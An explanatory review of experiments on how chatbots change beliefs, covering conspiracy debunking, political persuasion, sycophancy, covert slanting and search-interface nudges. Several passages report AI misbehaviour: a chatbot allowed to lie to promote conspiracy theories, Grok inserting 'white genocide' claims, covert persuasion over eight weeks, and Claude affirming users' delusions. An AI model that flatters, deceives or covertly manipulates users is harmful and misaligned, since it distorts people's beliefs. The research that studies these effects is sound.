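In the gun control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot that questioned their views ended up slightly less extreme than people who chatted about cats and dogs. Other researchers have tried to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which should be much harder to change. Psychologists often explain these as beliefs that people want to hold because they offer a sense of control, make someone feel unique or protect a group. If motivated reasoning keeps these beliefs in place, evidence should do little to change them.

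In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and a standard rebuttal may not address the details that convinced them, whereas a chatbot can respond to them.

In the experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept people who rated it above 50 and randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the chatbot. For those discussing the theory, the researchers gave the chatbot the person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported.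 All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief fell 16.8 points further in the debunking group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), where it fell by about 1%. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, they detected no rebound in belief.

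People's attachment to a theory still mattered. Among those who considered the theory most important to their worldview, the difference was 5.8 points, less than half the average, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Nearly three quarters of the first debunking group also remained at or above the midpoint after the conversation. But belief in fraud at the 2020 US election, a highly partisan conspiracy theory, fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group. Motivated reasoning may make such beliefs harder to change, but evidence can still weaken them.

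*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset that September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The two main results still hold, with belief falling by about 20% and the drop persisting for two months. Finer figures, such as the 5.8 points, come from the original paper and may have changed slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same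 data.

### Facts, tailoring and trust in machines

The conversations might have worked because of the facts in them, because the chatbot tailored its arguments to each person, or because people trust a machine to be impartial. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailored chatbot conversation among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. In both, the chatbot fact-checked the person's own claim. One version then argued with tailored information, and the other appealed to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that it was wrong, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to values therefore seem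 to have added little to the facts. But a simple denial is a weak comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a good general article would have worked as well.

The facts may also change how people feel about the group a belief concerns. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied the method in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The conversations durably reduced belief and made people more favourable towards Jews, according to the ADL, the American campaign group that supported the study. When Kobayashi and colleagues had people in Japan search for the truth about a rumour, belief in it also fell, but participants felt slightly colder towards the minority it concerned. The difference might be because a chatbot can rebut a claim without sending people through pages of hostile material, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

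People don't need to believe they are talking to a machine to be persuaded by one. Costello and colleagues told their participants they were talking to an AI, and those who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But in later experiments on political opinions, described below, participants were persuaded without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

### Conversation or just more information?

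*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation persuades people more than a written message. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to chatbots instructed to persuade them on a political issue. Others read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further through conversation than through the written message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%).

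These figures also reveal how much the message achieved by itself. If 2.94 points is 41% of the message's effect, GPT-4o's message moved opinions by

2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

and its conversations moved them by about 10.1. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 and 10.5 points. Reading 200 words therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and conversations averaged nine minutes. Even the remaining third may have come from the extra information people received rather than from the exchange itself.

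Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, this increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. But even a chatbot without a profile could respond to what someone typed, so this result shows only how much a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. It is also weak evidence about chatbots that use personal information to agree with someone, as some did in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

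The number of facts mattered more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive, but they were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2024 debunking study, by contrast, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

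Slowing the chatbot down was a better test of whether it persuaded people through information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI systems against people on ten UK policy issues. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

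The slower AI exchanged about as many messages with each person as before, but made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, though it remained persuasive. Much of the AI's advantage over people therefore came from how much it could say and how quickly.

Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48% also ended up supporting it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Fewer people should have switched sides if they mostly reasoned their way back to the conclusion they wanted.

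The participants who changed their minds did not necessarily reason well. Participants could barely tell which persuaders had made more false claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to argue back. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, politically engaged students spent extra time attacking arguments they disliked. A chatbot that produces dozens of claims in a few minutes may overcome this resistance partly by giving people more claims than they can check.

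### How long the change lasts

Changes in political opinion have faded more than the changes in conspiracy belief. A month after their first conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues retained 36 to 42% of the initial shift. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

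The debunking effect therefore looks unusual in lasting two months. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false may have little reason to believe it again, while news and conversations with friends keep pulling policy opinions back towards where they were. This is only a guess, because the studies used different chatbots and follow-up periods.

### Ordinary chatbots and political disagreements

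The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested six models without such instructions. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel, and measured their opinions on a 0-to-10 scale before and after. The policy topics covered 65 proposals in total.

In one study, about 44% of people who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views. Their average shifts on different proposals tended to match those in four deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. The group that discussed travel instead showed no such pattern.

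The 44% figure is a weak measure because it relies on self-reports, as the 1979 death penalty experiment did. The match with the polls is better evidence that the conversations informed people, since it uses opinions measured before and after. But deliberative polls don't measure truth, and two processes can move average opinion in the same direction for different reasons.

Disagreement between parties didn't shrink as it had in the polls.

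| Change in opinions, on a 0-to-10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |

The wider spread isn't clear evidence of entrenchment. The increase didn't differ reliably from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), and opinions can spread out when undecided people form a view. Also, more than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, where few people have long-standing party loyalties to defend.

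Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the parties didn't converge, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that people in the polls met citizens they disagreed with, whereas each chatbot user talked alone. The topic may matter too, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together on everyday decisions. People can still learn from a chatbot without moving closer to their political opponents.

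### Distrust and the backfire effect

People find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it favours the party they oppose. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Everyone had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind while remaining truthful. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

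Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The 28% figure may understate the warning's effect. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it couldn't measure ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale. If 0.2 points of the fall in each group would have happened anyway, the conversation accounted for 1.00 point without the warning and 0.66 with it, a reduction of 34%.

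DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that people might stop paying attention to a source they distrusted. Instead, those who got the strongest warning wrote and argued more, which resembles motivated reasoning. But questioning a slanted source is also reasonable, so this experiment has the identification problem that Tappin and colleagues described.

The warning weakened persuasion but didn't cause a backfire effect, in which arguing against a belief makes someone hold it more strongly. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, report signs of this effect in an exploratory study of US defence spending. They had 336 people rate their preferred level of spending before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for less spending, more spending or neither. They conclude that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot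 that argued for less, and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for more.

These figures look much less striking beside those for the neutral chatbot.

| Moved away from the persuasive chatbot's position | After the persuasive chatbot | After the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who raised their preferred spending | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals who lowered their preferred spending | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

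Among conservatives, the difference is only three people, which could easily be chance. Liberals were slightly less likely to cut their preferred spending after hearing an argument for increasing it than after a neutral conversation. The claim that over half of liberals resisted seems to include those who didn't change their answer. The paper's account of the 12 conservatives is also confusing, because it says eight of them chose lower spending. A few people may have hardened their views, but the experiment provides little evidence that the chatbot caused it.

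Wise and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have struggled to reproduce backfire effects from factual corrections. In 2010, Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections in realistic news articles could strengthen some people's political misperceptions. But in work published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on dozens of polarised issues with thousands of people and found that beliefs generally moved towards the facts.

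Even pessimistic evidence about corrections doesn't show that they usually backfire. One analysis combined 75 studies of science misinformation and put the average benefit of a correction at 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26. That would make corrections weak rather than harmful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute that corrections are weak. People may resent a chatbot that contradicts them, but contradiction rarely seems to strengthen their original belief.

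### Who chooses the chatbot's aim

In most of these studies, the researchers chose both the chatbot and its goal. Costello and colleagues' debunking chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs in people who already held them, but the same persuasive ability can also strengthen such beliefs.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It substantially raised or lowered average belief, depending on which side it argued, and people rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused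 to promote them. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions and training, and people's scepticism offers limited protection.

Outside an experiment, the user usually sets the aim of the conversation. A believer might ask for the best evidence that an election was stolen, object to the parts of the answer they dislike and ask again. An ordinary chatbot may correct them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in only 0.08 to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. But Tang and colleagues found much higher failure rates when their simulated user made a new argument each time instead of repeating the claim. A person with strong views and detailed knowledge of the theory is more likely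 to argue that way.

*DeliberationBench* comes closer to ordinary use, because its chatbots had no instructions to persuade. But the researchers encouraged people to explore their own views and gave them an opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. Someone looking for confirmation would probably begin differently. None of these experiments gave a comparable group the same time with a search engine, so they can't show that a chatbot loosens beliefs better than a search would.

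## What is known about chatbot choice and long-term use?

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use a chatbot, which one to use and what to ask it, and they may use it for years. A ten-minute experiment could therefore overstate the harm from a chatbot that entrenches beliefs, if people rarely discuss politics with it, or miss small effects that build up over time.

### How many people use chatbots for news and politics

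In 2026, 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called a chatbot their main source. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its annual report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Much of the growth was in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use isn't rising in the UK and US, where most of the experiments on beliefs took place.

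Weekly use of chatbots for news was higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). It was also above average among people who described themselves as very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, attitudes moved furthest apart among the most politically knowledgeable students. The average participant in an experiment may therefore respond differently from the people who most often ask chatbots political questions.

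Chatbots have begun to take some of search engines' share of news use, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But since so few people rely mainly on a chatbot, most chatbot users must also be using other sources. The Reuters Institute doesn't report in its chapter how many of them also look up the same stories on a search engine.

In a survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original news source from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news, so about 44% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through. We can't calculate the same figure for search without knowing how many people use it for news, so the gap between 4% and 19% doesn't show that chatbot users check less. People may also overstate how often they click, since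 ChatGPT users in Mittal and colleagues' diary study rarely mentioned checking an answer against another source.

Politics makes up a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the 5.75% rate, someone who starts ten conversations a week would have a broadly political one about every twelve days. Few people will match that average, because some never discuss politics and others do so constantly. Claude is popular with programmers, so the political share may be higher for other chatbots.

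### Do people choose the chatbot that agrees with them?

People tend to prefer an agreeable chatbot when they can compare it with a less agreeable one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

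The preference extends to opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which participants consistently preferred chatbots that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy.

This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable didn't increase demand for it. They didn't test a chatbot that was less agreeable than the ordinary one, but Naveed and Fain (2026) did in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a default with no special instructions, one told to be mildly agreeable, one told to be strongly agreeable, and an "objective" one told to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate. They then randomly assigned 200 people to one version each to discuss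 three policy statements, such as "A four-day workweek should become the standard".

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the default, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. Their ratings of the default and the two agreeable versions didn't differ significantly. The two studies' findings are compatible if people are happy with roughly the amount of agreement that chatbots already offer and dislike having less. If so, a company might lose some users' approval by making its chatbot less agreeable and would gain little by making it more agreeable.

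However, people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and how often it agreed.

The first row of the table comes from a separate test without participants, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The other rows show the share of discussions after which people's opinions or confidence changed.

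| | Objective | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

With the default chatbot, three quarters of opinion changes were away from neutral, compared with about half for the objective version. This could reflect entrenchment, but the measure would also count anyone who began neutral and then took a side. The study also had no group that skipped the conversation. With only about 50 people per version, the nine-point difference between the default and objective versions could be due to chance.

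There is little direct evidence on whether partisans choose chatbots that match their politics, such as whether conservatives prefer Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Eder and colleagues' results suggest that they might, as some viewers do with partisan television channels. But people choose a news channel for its news, whereas they use chatbots mostly for things unrelated to politics. Someone who picks a chatbot because it writes good code, or because her employer pays for it, will probably ask it her political questions too. She may also have less reason to look for a like-minded chatbot if her current one tends to agree with her.

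### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments to test agreement over time. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, so uncritical support could do harm.

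Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, even among users of the agreeing chatbot, who should have grown steadily more certain if agreement entrenched people a little more each time. They were more certain than users of the challenging chatbot but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. The agreeing chatbot also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that a single agreeable conversation made people rate themselves more highly.

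The differences that did appear concerned relationships. Users of the agreeing chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, although they spent no less time with other people. Because the group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly surveys, it is unclear whether the agreeing chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

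In their work on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot only with a critical one. An additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this suggests that much of the difference they found came from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

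Three weeks is still short, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. A commercial chatbot with memory could build on views it had already agreed with. The topics were also personal, so the experiment can't show what happens to political beliefs.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested political views over a similar period. It compared a non-political conversation with conversations in which a chatbot was told to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen one had no detectable effect. Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot, by contrast, had made people more certain. Perhaps people who already feel sure have little room to become surer, and are less likely to have heard the good arguments against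 their view than those for it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could change people's views by doing this more subtly. They built a chatbot service that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

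One group's chatbot argued against the user's existing position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

| | Shift towards the chatbot's side | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
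|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect may be zero. Velez and colleagues call their estimate of 0.034 statistically significant, but they used a one-sided test, and the 95% interval starts at zero.

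The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people kept about 40% of a shift in political opinion after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received a persuasive conversation because of their group assignment. The passages that named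 basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Covert slant shifted opinions more when the researchers told people what to discuss. Earlier in the study, they paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and randomly assigned them to a version that presented it favourably or one that gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later.

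That smaller test is probably the better guide to sycophancy. A chatbot designed to argue for basic income can do so only when a conversation allows it, but someone looking for confirmation raises the subject herself, and may do so every week. She is also less likely to notice the slant. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than others to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, whereas participants in several experiments judged chatbots that agreed with them to be unbiased.

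The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues doesn't show whether ordinary chatbots entrench beliefs, because it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

### What people write to chatbots, and with them

Conversation logs cover far more people than any experiment, including the rare ones who come to serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to rate each conversation for several risks, including that it could distort the user's beliefs about reality. A severe rating meant the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or given fabricated information.

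About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were rated severe. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The researchers consider this a lower bound because people don't always tell a chatbot what they came to believe or did next.

Beliefs most often became distorted when the chatbot agreed with something the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. In most conversations rated moderate or severe, the user looked for validation, got it and built on it. This resembles the feedback loop in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, where a chatbot could mislead people without stating anything false. Users also gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations.

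The severe cases include people who believed that they were prophets or that intelligence services were watching them. Claude affirmed these claims with words like "CONFIRMED", often over dozens of exchanges. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted such beliefs expressed no regret. These cases show that chatbots can fail badly with a small number of heavy users, but they are little evidence of what happens to someone who asks a few questions about immigration. Many of these users may have been delusional before they opened the chat, and it is impossible to tell from a log whether they would have got worse without it.

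The rates are also per conversation, not per person, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from following users across conversations. If 1,000 people had 100 conversations each, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76 severe conversations. The number of users at risk could then be anywhere from one (0.1%) to 76 (7.6%). Researchers also can't tell from single conversations whether a belief grows stronger over months.

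The automatic ratings add some uncertainty. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would still count as a match.

The share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues don't know why. Newer models may have behaved worse, or different people may have started sending feedback.

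Public posts provide a longer record. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, by enough to move the median author on each side into the most extreme 30%, but comments also became less hostile. The shift was concentrated among people who posted less often, whose comments also showed more signs of AI writing. Comments that seemed AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they answered.

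The finding by Wang and colleagues is the clearest sign of divergence over a long period, but it is based on people's posts rather than their beliefs. They scored political slant by matching words and phrases to speeches in Congress. If someone asks a chatbot to polish a comment, the new wording may sound more like a politician's and get a more extreme score, even though her views haven't changed.

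### The missing comparison with search

No published trial seems to have assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine for months and measured their beliefs before and after. Mittal and colleagues' nutrition study lasted only eight days and didn't concern disputed beliefs.

Such a trial looks feasible. More than 2,500 people completed the trial by Velez and colleagues, which measured the covert effect with a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations. A trial with the same precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations between chatbot and search users, far smaller than any of the direct comparisons could detect. Velez and colleagues also scored each person's change relative to the side that person started on, as a test of entrenchment requires.

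Keeping the two groups apart would be harder. People assigned to search would see AI Overviews unless the researchers hid them, and people assigned to a chatbot would probably still use Google. Both problems would make the tools look more alike than they are. Paying people to ask about politics every week would produce enough political conversations to study, but participants would no longer be free to choose their topics, and that freedom seems to limit chatbots' influence in ordinary use. Researchers could give set topics to a randomly chosen group and let the rest ask whatever they liked.

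## Which interface changes reduce confirmation-seeking?

To reduce confirmation-seeking, designers can ask users to search differently, broaden the results, label or hide some of them, or change how a chatbot replies. Researchers have tested each of these approaches, but mostly by counting clicks, grading replies or comparing average beliefs. Few have checked whether the changes reduced the influence of people's earlier views on their later ones.

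### Asking users to search differently

The simplest change, prompting people to search again, looks unlikely to have a large benefit. Leung and Urminsky asked 130 people to rate their beliefs about caffeine and google a query of their own, then prompted half of them to do a second search. If people notice that their first results are one-sided, a second search should weaken the link between their earlier and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.58 in the group that searched once and 0.73 in the group prompted to search again. The increase could be due to chance, but on a rough 95% interval, a second search might at best have lowered the correlation to about 0.50.

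Asking people to consider the opposite query worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, and asked how their beliefs might have differed with the other phrase. The benefits group rated caffeine 1.67 points higher than the risks group (5.16 vs. 3.49) when the question came after people had given their opinions, and 0.87 points higher (4.76 vs. 3.89) when it came before the search.

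In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky says these attempts to change users' behaviour didn't seem to work very well. But one question halved the effect of opposite queries, which is a fairly good result. The paper also concludes that changing the algorithm works better than prompting users, although none of its experiments compared the two directly.

The question may also have hinted that the researchers wanted a moderate answer. Participants didn't choose their own queries, so we can't tell whether the question would help people who word queries to suit their beliefs. Users would have to answer it before every search, and they might soon start to ignore it.

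### Broadening the results

A search engine can instead broaden the results for the user. Leung and Urminsky built one that could secretly replace the results of people's queries. In one experiment, 333 people wrote a query about caffeine and saw ten Google results for their own query, for caffeine's risks, for its benefits, or for both. Those who saw only benefits rated caffeine most favourably, followed by those who saw both. Those who saw results for their own query or only for risks rated it least favourably. Ordinary caffeine queries seem to return mostly unfavourable results, so broader results would make most people more positive about caffeine, whatever they believed beforehand.

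Three further experiments compared narrower with broader information. The first and third were about how thinking abilities change with age, which the researchers introduced through the debate over whether younger or older people make better leaders. In the first, a search engine returned either results for people's own queries or a balanced set. In the second, on caffeine, the engine alternated between results for the person's query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits".

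The third used two chatbots based on ChatGPT. The narrow one was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broad one was told to cover pros, cons and several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words, so the broad chatbot couldn't just give longer answers.

| Topic and tool | Participants | Average belief, narrower | Average belief, broader | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
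| Age and thinking, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.42 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| Age and thinking, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.39 |

Higher numbers mean a more positive view of ageing or caffeine. The last column is calculated from the published t statistics with the same formula as the earlier caffeine comparisons.

In all three experiments, users rated broader information about as useful and relevant as narrower information. The chatbot experiment was large enough to rule out a drop in either rating of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, each person saw only one version, so the ratings don't show which one people would choose if they saw both.

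These shifts in average belief show that broader information influenced people, but not that it made them more accurate or less dependent on their earlier beliefs. Suppose one person would rate ageing 2 after the narrow answer and another would rate it 5. If the broad answer raised both ratings by 0.6, the average would rise by 0.6, but the two would be as far apart as before. A chatbot that gave everyone a cheerful but misleading account of ageing could raise the average just as much.

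The best evidence that broader results weaken the influence of earlier beliefs still comes from the experiment in which half the participants used the query "caffeine health benefits and risks", but most of that influence remained even in that experiment. Testing accuracy requires a question with a known answer, such as what the hidden rule is in Batista and Griffiths' number-triple experiment.

An answer also has to be broad throughout, because ChatGPT's one-sided answers shifted beliefs despite the caveats at the end. Urminsky suggests that people respond to the relative weight of the evidence they see.

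Another approach is to make the query more neutral before searching, as Microsoft's AI version of Bing sometimes did. Urminsky says that on the topics where it did so, opposite queries no longer made users' beliefs diverge. But Bing selected which queries to reword, so those topics may have differed in other ways from caffeine, where the effect remained.

### Labels, hidden results and ranking alerts

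Even when a page of search results is balanced, people can open only the ones they like. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, tried to discourage this among 328 people with strong views on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Everyone saw twelve search results, six on each side. For one group, the researchers hid the four results that agreed most strongly with the person's view behind labels that warned of confirmation bias and suggested choosing something else. To see a hidden result, people had to click a button acknowledging the risk. A second group had four random results hidden in the same way, and a third had none.

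Results that agreed with the user's view received 58% of clicks when nothing was hidden, 54% when random results were hidden, and 34% when the agreeing results were hidden. The drop to 34% may overstate the reduction in selective exposure, because people mostly avoided hidden results whatever their viewpoint. Hidden results made up a third of the page but received only about 10% of clicks in both groups that had them, even though the warning was wrong for many of the randomly hidden results.

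A simple calculation shows how little people's preferences need to have changed. With the four most agreeable results hidden, the eight visible ones included only two that agreed with the user. If 10% of clicks went to hidden results and the rest fell at random on the visible ones, the agreeable share would be

0.10 + 0.90 × 2/8 ≈ 0.33

which is almost exactly the 34% that Rieger and colleagues observed. People could have produced this result simply by clicking what was easiest to see.

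*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment, with 307 people, that separated the label from the extra effort by leaving some labeled results visible. The label alone reduced clicks on results that agreed with people's views when the researchers labeled those, but it didn't reduce clicks on results they labeled at random. Hiding results reduced clicks in both cases. Both the label and the effort therefore had an effect, but only the label let people ignore a warning that didn't apply. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, and recommend helping them make their own choices.

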